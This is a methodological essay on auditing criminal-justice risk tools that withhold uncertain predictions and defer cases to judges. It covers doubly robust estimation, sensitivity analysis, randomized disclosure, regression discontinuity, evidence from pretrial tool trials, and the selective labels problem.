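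Suppose group B consists of 400 clear cases and 600 borderline ones. The tool decides all the clear cases and 100 randomly selected borderline cases. It is right in 350 of the clear cases and 50 of the borderline cases it decides, so its accuracy on decided cases is 400/500, or 80%, as before. If it is equally accurate on the 500 borderline cases it declined, it would have been right in 250 of them, and its full-coverage accuracy is 650/1,000, or 65%.

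### The doubly robust estimator

Real cases vary more than the two kinds in the example above, so the auditor needs statistical models. The auditor fits one model, m(X), to the decided cases to estimate the chance that the tool's prediction is right for a case with facts X. A second model, q(X), estimates the chance that the tool gives a prediction at all for such a case. The plug-in estimator averages m(X) over all cases, decided and deferred. Inverse probability weighting uses only q(X) and gives each decided case a weight of 1/q(X). A correct borderline prediction in the example therefore counts six times, once for itself and five times for the deferred cases like it.

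The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

estimate = (1/n) · Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + (Dᵢ / q(Xᵢ)) · (Sᵢ − m(Xᵢ)) ]

The sum runs over all n cases. The first term is the plug-in guess. The difference Sᵢ − m(Xᵢ) is the error of that guess in a case where the auditor can check it. Dividing by q(Xᵢ) gives more weight to errors in the kinds of cases the tool rarely decides. Deferred cases contribute only the first term because their Dᵢ is 0.

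If either model is right, the correction removes the error caused by the other. The table below shows the three methods' results for the group B example, where the true accuracy is 65%. In the mistaken accuracy model, the tool is right in 80% of borderline cases instead of 50%. In the mistaken abstention model, the tool decides half of the borderline cases instead of a sixth.

| Mistaken model | Plug-in | Inverse probability weighting | Doubly robust |
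|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 65% | 65% |
| Abstention | 65% | 45% | 65% |
| Both | 83% | 45% | 77% |

In the second row, for instance, the plug-in guess is 350 + 480 = 830 correct predictions. But for the 100 borderline cases that the tool decided, the model's estimate was 80 correct predictions, and the actual number was 50. Multiplying this shortfall of 30 by six gives 180, and subtracting that from 830 leaves 650.

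If the two models are flexible, neither is likely to be exactly right. Choe and colleagues show that the remaining bias is at most the typical error of one model times the typical error of the other, divided by ε. Two moderately good models therefore give a very good estimate, unless the tool almost never decides some kind of case. They also recommend cross-fitting, which means splitting the data into parts and applying to each part models fitted on all the others. This prevents a flexible model from being used on cases it has already been fitted to.

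A 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96·√(V/n), where V is the variance of the bracketed quantity across cases. In the group B example, the interval runs from about 59% to 71% when both models are right. This interval is valid when the sample size is chosen in advance. Choe and colleagues give a somewhat wider one for auditors who want to check the results repeatedly as cases come in.

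The auditor can compare demographic groups by running the whole procedure separately on each group's cases and subtracting one estimate from the other. If no one is in both groups, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two estimates' variances. Fitting the models separately matters because accuracy and abstention may depend on the same facts in different ways in each group. Both conditions must also hold within each group. If the tool sometimes decides borderline cases in group A but never in group B, the estimate for A may be sound, but the estimate for B is not, so the estimated gap is not sound either.

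The accuracy estimate needs outcomes only for the cases the tool decided, whereas a log of withheld predictions is useless without outcomes for the deferred cases too. Estimating false positive rates with the same estimator would also require outcomes for the deferred cases, because the auditor would have to restrict the calculation to people who did not reoffend.

### How well it works in a simulation

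Choe and colleagues tested the method by comparing two classifiers on the same simulated cases, rather than one tool on two groups. Each run had 2,000 cases, scattered evenly over a square. The right answer for each case depended on which side of a straight line it fell, except that 15% of the answers were flipped at random. One classifier used that line, and the other used a curved boundary that was partly wrong. Each abstained 80% of the time near its own boundary and 20% of the time elsewhere.

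On the cases they decided, the straight-line classifier had an accuracy of 0.86 and the curved classifier 0.81. Across all cases, including those they declined, the accuracies were 0.86 and 0.74. The curved classifier had abstained on many cases it would have gotten wrong, so the gap on decided cases was less than half the gap on all cases.

Over 1,000 runs, they counted how often each method's 95% interval for the gap missed the true value. A valid method misses about 5% of the time. The average interval width is in parentheses.

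| How the two models were fitted | Plug-in | Inverse probability weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear and logistic regression | 100% (0 points) | 76% (9 points) | 100% (4 points) |
| Random forest | 64% (2 points) | 14% (13 points) | 5% (7 points) |
| Combination of several methods | 91% (1 point) | 3% (12 points) | 5% (6 points) |

The plug-in results are the most misleading for an auditor, because their intervals are very narrow and usually miss the true value. Inverse probability weighting does better when the models are flexible, but its intervals are about twice as wide as the doubly robust ones. Despite its name, the doubly robust method failed in the top row. The classifiers abstained in a band along their boundaries, which a linear model cannot represent, so both of the auditor's models were wrong and the intervals missed the true value every time. Courts and agencies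 often prefer simple regressions because they are easy to explain, but using them here would have invalidated the audit.

In a further simulation, the doubly robust intervals stayed reliable only when the tool made predictions for at least about 20% of each kind of case. That figure is specific to this simulation. The paper's other experiments used photographs, and none of the experiments used criminal justice data.

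### When the tool uses facts the auditor cannot see

Choe and colleagues prove that the missing-at-random condition holds if the audit cases are independent of the data used to train the tool. When the tool decides whether to abstain, it has no access to the person's later outcome. If it defers one person's case but not that of another person with identical inputs, the difference is therefore due to chance.

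The proof assumes that X includes everything the tool uses, but an outside auditor may not have all of that information. Suppose 200 people have the same age and record, which is all the auditor knows about them. The tool also uses whether their housing is stable. For the 100 with stable housing, it gives a prediction 80% of the time and is right in 80% of cases. For the 100 without, it gives a prediction 20% of the time and is right in 50% of cases. The auditor sees 100 predictions, of which 64 + 10 = 74 are right, and concludes that the tool is 74% accurate for people like these. Its accuracy across all 200, including the cases it declined, would be 65%. Collecting more cases or fitting a better model to the same information would not correct the estimate. If unstable housing is more common in group B, the estimate will overstate the tool's accuracy more for group B and hide part of the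 gap between the groups.

The condition can also fail if the audit data overlap with the training data. A vendor may have built the tool from the same county archive that the auditor plans to use. The outcomes of the people in that archive could then have shaped the deferral rule, so abstention would carry information about who reoffended. The auditor can avoid this by using cases that came in after the vendor finished the tool.

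The auditor cannot check the condition from the data, because the predictions that would refute it are the missing ones. But the auditor can ask how badly the condition would have to fail to change the conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, developed this approach for missing outcomes and applied it to personal loans at an Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences between funded and unfunded applications, the bank's credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated a "breakdown" level, the size of hidden difference at which that disparity would vanish.

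A similar calculation works for withheld predictions. Suppose the doubly robust estimates are 77.5% for group A and 65% for group B, and that withheld predictions could be up to d points more or less accurate than given predictions in cases that look the same to the auditor. The group A estimate could then be too high by 0.1·d and the group B estimate too low by 0.5·d, so the smallest possible gap is 12.5 − 0.6·d. It reaches zero when d is about 21 points. In the housing example, withheld predictions were right 56% of the time and given ones 74%, a difference of 18 points, so a difference large enough to erase the gap is plausible, but it would have to run in opposite directions in the two groups.

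### When the tool never decides a kind of case

Positivity is the more serious obstacle, because most abstention rules violate it by design. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) confirms that the usual rule is a fixed threshold. A tool that defers everyone with a risk between 30% and 70%, for example, will never give a prediction for someone at 55%. That leaves no comparable cases to reweight, and m(X) can only extrapolate from people with quite different risks. Rules that defer at random, such as those of Canetti and colleagues, can satisfy positivity.

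The software will produce an estimate anyway. Choe and colleagues ran their estimator on two image classifiers that shared one underlying model and abstained below fixed thresholds. The true gap between the classifiers was zero, and the estimator's interval included zero. They attribute this to luck, since the classifiers abstained on similar images and happened to score similarly on them. An auditor would not know the true gap, and so could not have told whether the interval was right.

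Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, take an approach between extrapolation and the widest limits. They estimate what the data can identify and put limits on the rest by assuming that average results change only gradually between similar cases. Their work is about evaluating decision policies in general, but the same idea applies here. Suppose the tool defers group B cases with a deferral score below 20 and is right 60% of the time for cases just above that threshold. If accuracy changes by at most 1 percentage point for each point of the score, it lies between 50% and 70% at a score of 10, and between 40% and 80% at zero. If deferred cases are spread evenly over the scores, their average accuracy lies between 50% and 70%, which puts full-coverage accuracy between 65% and 75%. If accuracy can change twice as fast, full-coverage accuracy lies between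 60% and 80%.

Both ranges are much narrower than 40% to 90%. But the auditor has to use judgement to set the limit on the rate of change, because the deferred cases provide no evidence about it. Khan and colleagues suggest trying several values and showing how the conclusion depends on them. A vendor and a critic could still reasonably choose different limits.

### Making the tool answer some of the cases at random

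Choe and colleagues think a regulator should require vendors to give evaluators a version of the tool that reveals its prediction in at least an agreed share of the cases where it would otherwise abstain. The vendor would keep most of the withheld predictions, but the evaluator would get enough of them to estimate the rest. Choe and colleagues worry that vendors can use abstention to avoid blame, and cite a federal investigation of Tesla that, by their account, found 16 incidents in which Autopilot handed control back to the driver seconds before a crash.

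Suppose the tool in the worked example defers by a fixed rule, and a lottery reveals one in five of its withheld predictions. The auditor receives 20 from group A and 100 from group B. If 50 of group B's 100 are correct, then about 250 of its 500 withheld predictions are correct, and full-coverage accuracy for group B is about 65%. A lottery that gives every deferred case the same chance also solves the problem of hidden facts, because selection doesn't depend on housing or any other information available to the tool. The auditor can use the proportion correct without modeling accuracy. Someone other than the vendor should run the lottery, because the vendor could otherwise choose which predictions to reveal.

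Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, call random abstention "impractical in the context of deferring systems". They do not argue the point at length, but they describe deferral as a fixed threshold on a score and cite a proof that such a threshold is optimal. Their own method does not require random abstention because it compares the human and the tool only near the threshold. Khan and colleagues note that randomizing can also be ethically prohibitive when some of the actions are undesirable and the stakes are high. Under a live lottery, some defendants would by chance get a prediction that the tool's designers considered too unreliable to use.

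A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests that courts can manage the practical side of randomization. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool that scores the risk of missing court, of a new crime and of a new violent crime. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that staff gave the judge the assessment only if the case number ended in an even digit. A county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), reports that the randomization ran for two and a half years and that half of eligible defendants received an assessment at their first hearing. However, the judge still made every decision, so the randomization affected only what the judge read. If the tool's answer replaced the judge's, randomly choosing which cases it answers would be much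 harder to defend.

### Computing the predictions without showing them to the judge

The ethical objection is to using the withheld predictions, and an auditor only needs to see them. In Dane County, staff calculated the assessment in every case, even when the judge never received it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues later compared the hidden recommendations with the judge's decisions in 943 such cases (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024). The two differed in 284 cases (30%). In 195 of these, the tool recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it. In the other 89, the judge imposed cash bail when the tool had recommended release without it. This tool did not abstain, but an abstaining tool could keep the same kind of record for the cases it defers.

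Medicine routinely does this in "silent trials", where a model runs on current patients while doctors cannot see its output. *STEP* (2026), a paper on software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *The silent trial* reports on a model that detects a kidney blockage in infants. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the model's performance fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial. The researchers traced the problem partly to changes in the patients' ages and the image format, and after corrections the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91. A court that wants to know how its tool performs on deferred cases should log the predictions as the cases arrive, along with the inputs and software version used, because running the tool on old files years later could give different answers.

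The remaining obstacle is getting the withheld predictions from the vendor. Palomba and colleagues expect some owners to be reluctant to share them with an outside auditor, and suggest that they may not be legally required to, since the predictions were never the system's actual output. Choe and colleagues add that an evaluator also needs to know when the tool tends to abstain. The log should therefore mark each case as decided or deferred.

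If a vendor refuses to hand over the full log, a random sample of it may be an acceptable compromise. For group B in the worked example, the full log gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 68% for full-coverage accuracy. Using a random fifth of the withheld predictions widens the interval to about 60% to 70% and doesn't change how any defendant's case is handled.

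## Does sending cases to judges help every group equally?

The effect of deferral is the judges' accuracy minus the tool's accuracy on the same deferred cases. In the worked example, judges got 60 of group A's 100 deferred cases right and the tool would have got 55, so the effect is +5 percentage points. In group B, judges got 300 of 500 right and the tool would have got 250, so the effect is +10 points. Judges were 60% accurate for both groups, so deferral helped group B more because the tool would have been less accurate on its cases.

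A group's overall gain also depends on the share of its cases that go to judges. It equals that share multiplied by the effect of deferral on those cases.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the tool decided every case | 77.5% | 65% | 12.5 points |
| Share of cases deferred | 10% | 50% | |
| Effect of deferral | +5 points | +10 points | |
| Overall gain | +0.5 points | +5 points | |
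| Accuracy of tool and judges together | 78% | 70% | 8 points |

Deferral therefore narrows the gap from 12.5 points to 8. Accuracy on decided cases is 80% for both groups, so it shows neither the gap nor the narrowing. Part of the narrowing occurs because group B has more deferred cases. If the effect had been +5 points in both groups, group B would have gained 2.5 points overall and the gap would have shrunk to 10.5.

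If judges are less accurate than the tool, a higher deferral rate does more harm. If judges had got only 225 of group B's 500 cases right, deferral would have lowered group B's accuracy by 5 points and widened the gap between the groups to 15.5 points.

Accuracy can also rise while one kind of error becomes more common. Suppose half of group B's 500 deferred people would reoffend, and the tool would have wrongly labelled 125 people high risk and missed 125 reoffenders. Cautious judges might make only 200 errors, 150 of which could be unnecessary detentions. Accuracy for the deferred people would still rise by 10 points, but their false positive rate would also rise, from 50% to 60%.

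### When the auditor has the withheld predictions

Palomba and colleagues analyse deferral the way medical researchers analyse a treatment. Each case has two potential results, one if the judge decides it and one if the tool does. T(1) is 1 if the judge would be right and 0 otherwise, and T(0) is defined the same way for the tool. The effect of deferring the case is T(1) − T(0). It is +1 if the judge avoids a mistake the tool would have made, −1 if the judge makes a mistake the tool would have avoided, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

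In most studies of cause and effect, researchers can observe only one of the two possible results for each person. For example, a patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. A tool that leaves some cases to judges is an exception, because it can still compute a prediction for a case that a judge decides. An auditor who has these withheld predictions and the outcomes can average T(1) − T(0) over each group's deferred cases.

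Palomba and colleagues prove the relationship in the table, which is useful when a vendor refuses to release individual predictions but discloses the tool's full-coverage accuracy for each group. To estimate the effect of deferral on the deferred cases, the auditor can subtract that accuracy from whole-system accuracy and divide the difference by the share deferred. For group A, this is (78 − 77.5)/0.1, or 5 points. But the division magnifies errors, so if the vendor's figure for group A were off by half a point, the estimate would be off by 5 points.

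Tests of seven deferral methods used simulated data and four real datasets, none of them about crime. Deferral usually helped, and the average effect per deferred case tended to be larger when fewer cases were deferred. For offensive posts on social media, the effect rose from about 2 points when people handled every post to about 30 points when they handled only a tenth. The exception was galaxy photographs, where the effect was negative whenever people handled more than 30% of the photographs, because the model was better at the task than the human annotators.

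### Comparing the effect between groups

One dataset had about 4,400 chest X-rays, and the task was to spot cloudy areas in the lungs. When the model kept 80% of the images and left the rest to human experts, the effect of deferral was about +21 points overall and +26 points for men. For women, it was smaller and not statistically different from zero. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits male patients but not female patients.

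The evidence does not support that conclusion. An effect can be significant in one group and not in another even if the true effects are equal, for instance because one group has fewer cases. Only a fifth of the images were set aside for testing, so the result is based on roughly 180 deferred images, divided between men and women. The main analysis also required a p-value below 0.000075 because it involved several hundred tests. If the same threshold applied here, even a sizeable effect for women could have missed it.

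The same problem arises in the worked example. Suppose that in group B's deferred cases, judges avoided 120 of the tool's mistakes and made 70 that the tool would have avoided, and that in group A's they avoided 20 and made 15. The standard error of the effect is √((d − e²)/n), where d is the share of deferred cases in which either the judge or the tool was right but not both, e is the effect and n is the number of deferred cases. The 95% interval for the effect is about +5 to +15 points in group B and −7 to +17 in group A. An auditor might report from these intervals that deferral helps group B and not group A.

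But the auditor needs an interval for the difference between the two effects. The variance of that difference is the sum of the two effects' variances. Here, deferral helps group B by an estimated 5 points more than group A, but the interval runs from −8 to +18, so the data are also compatible with deferral helping group A more.

### When the withheld predictions are missing

Without the tool's predictions for the cases it sends to judges, an auditor has no case that both the tool and a judge have decided. Palomba and colleagues suggest a regression discontinuity design, which researchers use when a fixed cut-off determines who receives something. For example, students who just miss the mark for a scholarship are much like students who just reach it, so if their later results differ, the scholarship is the likely reason. In the same way, an auditor can compare cases just below the deferral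 threshold, which judges decide, with cases just above it, which the tool decides.

Let S be the deferral score, t the threshold, and T equal to 1 if whoever decided the case got it right. Then

effect at the threshold = lim(s↑t) E[T | S = s] − lim(s↓t) E[T | S = s]

This is judges' accuracy as scores approach t from below, minus the tool's accuracy as scores approach t from above. (Palomba and colleagues use a score that is higher for deferred cases, so they subtract in the opposite order.)

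Suppose the tool sends cases that score below a threshold of 20 to judges. In group B, the tool's accuracy would be 40% at a score of zero and would rise by 1 percentage point for each point of the score, reaching 60% at the threshold. Judges' accuracy rises more slowly, from 58% at zero to 62% at the threshold. At the threshold, deferring to judges therefore raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. An auditor who compared all cases within 5 points of the threshold would find that judges were right in about 61.5% of their cases and the tool in about 62.5% of its cases, and would wrongly conclude that deferral slightly lowers accuracy. The tool does better in this comparison only because its cases are easier. To avoid this mistake, Palomba and colleagues fit a separate line on each side of the threshold, give more weight to cases near it, and measure the distance between the lines at the threshold.

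The design depends on a continuity assumption, which is that the accuracy judges would have and the accuracy the tool would have both change smoothly as the score passes the threshold. If they do, any jump in observed accuracy there must come from the change of decision-maker. The assumption could fail if court staff know the rule and adjust an entry to keep certain cases away from a judge, because the cases just above the threshold would then be unusual.

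An auditor can look for signs that the assumption is wrong, such as a jump at the threshold in the number of cases or in facts fixed beforehand, like age or prior convictions. A jump in accuracy at other scores, where the decision-maker stays the same, is also a warning sign. Passing these checks does not prove the assumption, because nobody observes judges' decisions above the threshold or the tool's predictions below it.

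The auditor also needs the deferral scores, or at least a ranking of cases by score, not just a list of the cases the tool deferred. A vendor that guards its predictions may hesitate to share the scores too, since the simplest kind shows how close each person was to the cut-off, though a ranking discloses less. Tools built as points tables may have only two or three possible scores near the threshold, which is too few to fit a line with confidence.

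The biggest limitation is that the result applies only at the threshold. In the example, judges beat the tool in group B by 2 points at the threshold but by 18 points at a score of zero, and by 10 points on average if the deferred cases are evenly spread between those scores. If judges' advantage in group A were 4 points at the threshold and 5 points on average, the auditor would wrongly conclude that deferral helped group A more.

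The result is more useful for deciding where to put the threshold. If the effect there is positive, sending slightly more cases to judges should raise accuracy, and if it is negative, sending slightly fewer should. If the effect is positive for one group and negative for the other, no single threshold is best for both. A court that used to leave every case to judges can also use the design to estimate what the tool has changed for cases at the threshold, because the effect of giving a case to the tool is the effect of sending it to a judge with the sign reversed.

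With real data, most of Palomba and colleagues' estimates at the threshold were not statistically significant, partly because the test sets were small. An auditor can learn about a wider range of scores if the threshold has varied over time or between courts. This requires the same tool, comparable judges and further assumptions about how accuracy varies with the score.

### Judges who override a pretrial tool

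The human decisions in these experiments came from annotators and medical experts. Since no court is known to use a recidivism tool that hides its uncertain predictions, no one has directly measured the effect of deferring cases to real judges. The closest evidence comes from judges who receive a recommendation in every case and sometimes reject it.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk tool. They compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, for example, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the court had instead released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. This removes the effect of leniency, so a judge does better or worse than the tool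 only if she is better or worse at telling which defendants are risky. Judges detained some people whom the tool would have released, so Angelova and colleagues estimated how those people would have behaved, using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges with different release rates.

Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and rearrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

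The better and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor could not have told them apart by their override rates. They also had similar demographics and experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to lie in how they used information the tool did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

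Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed defendants separately by race. Overrides tended to do harm within each racial group, but this does not establish that decisions were equally accurate across groups. The researchers also report that the better judges outperformed the tool on both fairness and accuracy.

Deferral could help even in a court where overrides do harm, so these figures are not an estimate of its effect. Judges who override the tool choose which recommendations to reject, including ones where the tool is usually right. When the tool abstains, judges decide the cases where its predictions are least certain, and they have more room to improve on it there.

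Differences between judges matter more directly, because the effect of deferral on each group depends on which judges hear its cases. Suppose a third of the deferred cases in the worked example go to judges who are 70% accurate and the rest to judges who are 55% accurate, for an average of 60%. If the 70% judges do not sit in the courthouse that hears group B's cases, the effect of deferral for group B drops from +10 points to +5.

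### Judges with and without a risk score

In the Dane County trial, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random half of cases. The trial helps show what a judge loses when a tool gives no prediction. Ben-Michael and colleagues published their latest analysis in September 2025, covering 1,891 first arrests, or about 40% of the cases in the trial.

The judge paid some attention to the assessment. The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in 30% of cases without the assessment and 24% of cases with it. But seeing the assessment did not significantly change the judge's error rate, the share of unnecessary cash bail orders, or the share of releases followed by a new arrest, either overall or separately for white, non-white, male and female defendants. Randomization made it possible to estimate the change in unnecessary bail orders. Because the cases with and without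 the assessment were alike, any increase in successful releases implied an equal decrease in unnecessary bail.

In an earlier analysis of preliminary data, Imai and colleagues also found little overall effect and no substantial change in racial differences. They did find some signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women at every risk level and stricter towards men rated as risky, which would widen an existing difference between the sexes.

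Ben-Michael and colleagues asked what would have happened if the court had always followed the tool. They could calculate only a range of possible results, but it was narrow enough to show that the tool would have produced more unnecessary bail orders than the judge did. For non-white defendants, the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. The results for white defendants and for women were ambiguous. As with the X-rays, these results do not show that the gap between the tool and the judge was larger for non-white defendants than for white ones.

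This seems to contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a tool, but the studies covered different places and tools and also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well judges and the tool ranked defendants by risk. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 36% of the cases where the judge had not seen the assessment, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A tool that ranked defendants well could still have made more unnecessary bail recommendations because its cut-off was stricter. This matters most for new violent crime, which Ben-Michael and colleagues recorded in only 5% of cases. When an outcome is that rare, nearly every decision for bail counts as an error, so the judge or tool that chooses bail more often will look less accurate.

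They also searched for the best way to divide cases between the judge and the tool, which is close to designing a deferral rule. Among rules based on the assessment's three risk scores, they chose the one with the best guaranteed result. Under that rule, the judge would follow the tool only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were fairly high and the tool had also flagged a risk of violence. The guaranteed improvement over leaving every case to the judge was just 0.4 percentage points.

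In a newer trial in four Utah counties, the judges were harsher than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests, which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. Judges imposed cash bail where the tool recommended release in 52.7% of the cases decided without the assessment and 46.1% of those decided with it. Seeing the score seems to have made judges somewhat more lenient, but they still rejected many release recommendations. If a tool like this deferred cases in Utah, the people in those cases would probably face more bail orders than under the tool alone, whereas in Dane County they would face fewer.

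*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk tools and judges, concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If that is right, judges may lose little accuracy when a tool withholds its prediction. But the trials in the review average over all cases, and a score might have a larger or smaller effect in cases where the tool is uncertain.

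### A judge's decision is not a prediction

Scoring a judge's decision as a correct or incorrect prediction ignores how much the judge minds each kind of mistake. Suppose a judge considers an unnecessary detention c times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. The judge will prefer to detain anyone whose risk of a new crime is above c/(1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c = 1 and about 33% when c = 0.5.

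Suppose 100 deferred people each have a 40% chance of reoffending, and two judges both know this. The judge with c = 1 has a 50% threshold for detention, releases everyone, and is correct in about 60 cases. The judge with c = 0.5 has a 33% threshold, detains everyone, and is correct in about 40. Their accuracy differs by 20 points even though they have the same information. If a single judge used the 50% threshold for group A and the 33% threshold for group B, deferral would look less helpful for group B because the judge treated the groups unequally. Giving the judge better information about group B would not fix this.

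Cash bail adds complications. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that some people pay and go home, while others stay in jail despite being granted release, for example because immigration authorities have asked the jail to hold them. They count a bail order as correct if the person would have been rearrested after release without bail. Imai and colleagues object that this ignores what happens after a judge imposes bail. Some people would be rearrested either way, so bail wouldn't prevent it, and others might be rearrested only because of the bail order. Their alternative assigns penalties to both the decision and its results, and can include regret over an unnecessary bail order. In Utah, judges with the assessment tended to do better when these calculations penalized bail heavily.

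An audit can report false positives and false negatives separately and show how the effect of deferral on each group changes with the weight given to each kind of mistake, but it cannot determine how bad each kind is. Comparing the tool and the judge at the same detention rate, as Angelova and colleagues did, helps to separate skill at judging risk from strictness. If judges do better than the tool at equal detention rates but not at their actual rates, the problem is how often they detain people, not how well they judge risk.

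### How judges may react to an abstention

In the Dane County trial, a missing assessment meant only that the case number was odd, so it told the judge nothing about the defendant. When an abstaining tool gives no prediction, the judge learns that the case was hard to predict. Some judges might detain the defendant out of caution, and others might read the file more carefully. The trial's results can't be used to predict either reaction, because judges in the trial never received that information.

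Experiments outside the courts suggest that telling people a model has deferred a case can affect their accuracy. Palomba and colleagues describe a study by Bondi and colleagues in which people checked wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. Telling them about the deferral improved their accuracy on photographs the model would have got right, but had no significant effect on those it would have got wrong. This is discouraging because a court defers cases in the hope that judges will catch the tool's mistakes. In another study that Palomba and colleagues cite, by Hemmer and colleagues, people did better when the model chose cases that suited their strengths, even when nobody told them that it had deferred.

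A judge's record from before the tool was introduced may be a poor guide to the effect of deferral, because the judge now sees a different mix of cases and knows that the tool deferred them. If the tool defers half of the cases in group B and a tenth of those in group A, a judge who treats deferral as a bad sign will mostly disadvantage group B.

A court could test for this by varying what it tells judges about deferred cases. In a random half, the file could say that the tool was too uncertain to give a prediction, and in the other half it could say only that no prediction is available. Judges would also have to see the neutral wording in some cases that the tool had not deferred, such as those with missing records, or they would soon work out that it meant the tool had deferred the case.

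## What if nobody knows whether the person would have reoffended?

In the worked example, the auditor knew whether each decision was right, but a real auditor often cannot know, because a person in jail has little chance to commit a new offence outside it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes how bail decisions hide the outcomes that pretrial tools are meant to predict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because past decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

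The problem is milder at sentencing. Pennsylvania counts recidivism from a person's release, so most people it imprisons eventually have an outcome. But the auditor sees what they did after prison, which may not be what they would have done after a community sentence.

Missing outcomes are harder to deal with when the tool leaves some cases to judges. Judges detain some of the people in these cases, so the auditor can't observe whether they would have reoffended if released, and may also lack the tool's predictions for them. If the tool defers cases where its predictions are uncertain, these people's outcomes are also the hardest to guess from the recorded facts.

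### What missing outcomes do to the worked example

Suppose judges detain 20 of the 100 people in group A's deferred cases and 200 of the 500 in group B's. Suppose also, for now, that the auditor knows every outcome in the decided cases. A release counts as right if the person does not reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Decided cases: tool right | 720 of 900 | 400 of 500 |
| Deferred and released: judge right | 52 of 80 | 240 of 300 |
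| Deferred and detained: outcome unknown | 20 | 200 |
| Whole-system accuracy if every detention was wrong | 77.2% | 64% |
| Whole-system accuracy if every detention was right | 79.2% | 84% |

The gap (A minus B) is therefore between 77.2 − 84 = −6.8 points and 79.2 − 64 = +15.2 points. As with withheld predictions, the width of each group's range equals the share of cases with something missing, and more data of the same kind would not narrow the range.

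An auditor who wants a single number for the accuracy gap can take several shortcuts, but they give different results. Dropping the detained people gives an accuracy of 772/980, or 78.8%, for group A and 640/800, or 80%, for group B, which puts B ahead by 1.2 points. If the court's file shows no new arrest for people in jail and the auditor takes that to mean they would not have reoffended, A is ahead by 13.2 points. If the auditor trusts the judges and counts every detention as right, B is ahead by 4.8 points. The true gap is 8 points in A's favor, because 8 of group A's 20 detained people and 60 of group B's 200 would have reoffended.

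Dropping the detained people reverses the gap because judges detained 40% of the people in group B's deferred cases and only 20% in group A's. In group B, they released mainly people who were unlikely to reoffend, so their release decisions look more accurate there (80% right, against 65% in group A). *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns of a similar problem in designing decision rules, where a rule can make the accepted people look alike across groups without treating the whole population equally.

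Courts also detain people whom the tool has labelled high risk, so it is optimistic to assume that every outcome is known in decided cases. If courts detained 90 such people in group A and 100 in group B, the range would grow from 2 points to 11 for group A and from 20 to 30 for group B, and the range for the gap would grow from 22 to 41. All the extra missing outcomes would belong to people labelled high risk, so the auditor would know least about false positives. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that accuracy measured only on known outcomes may be too high if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. They add that this could mislead anyone checking a system against the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate.

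The effect of deferral can sometimes be estimated more precisely than accuracy. If a judge detains someone whom the tool would have labelled high risk, both are right or both are wrong, so the missing outcome doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose that, according to the log of withheld predictions, the tool would have labelled 80 of group B's 200 detained people low risk, and that among the 300 released people, judges were right 240 times and the tool would have been right 150 times. The judges' lead of 90 would fall to 10 if none of those 80 people would have reoffended, and rise to 170 if all of them would have, so the effect of deferral lies between +2 and +34 percentage points. Apart from sampling error, the auditor would know that deferral helped group B without knowing whether anyone in jail would have reoffended.

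### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would detain, and auditors can then see whether those people reoffend.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, uses differences in leniency between judges in a method called contraction. Suppose a lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 people, of whom 20 reoffend. A stricter judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 70, of whom 13 reoffend. The auditor takes the lenient judge's 90 released people and removes the 20 with the highest risk scores from the tool. If 9 of those 20 reoffended, 11 reoffenders remain among the other 70, so the tool has done better than the strict judge at the same release rate. The auditor doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because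 everyone in the comparison was released.

Contraction cannot test a tool at release rates above the most lenient judge's. It also counts only released people who reoffend, so it does not show how many detentions were unnecessary and cannot measure the accuracy of the whole system. Kleinberg and colleagues applied similar reasoning to bail decisions in 2018, and Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges' release rates in their study of overrides.

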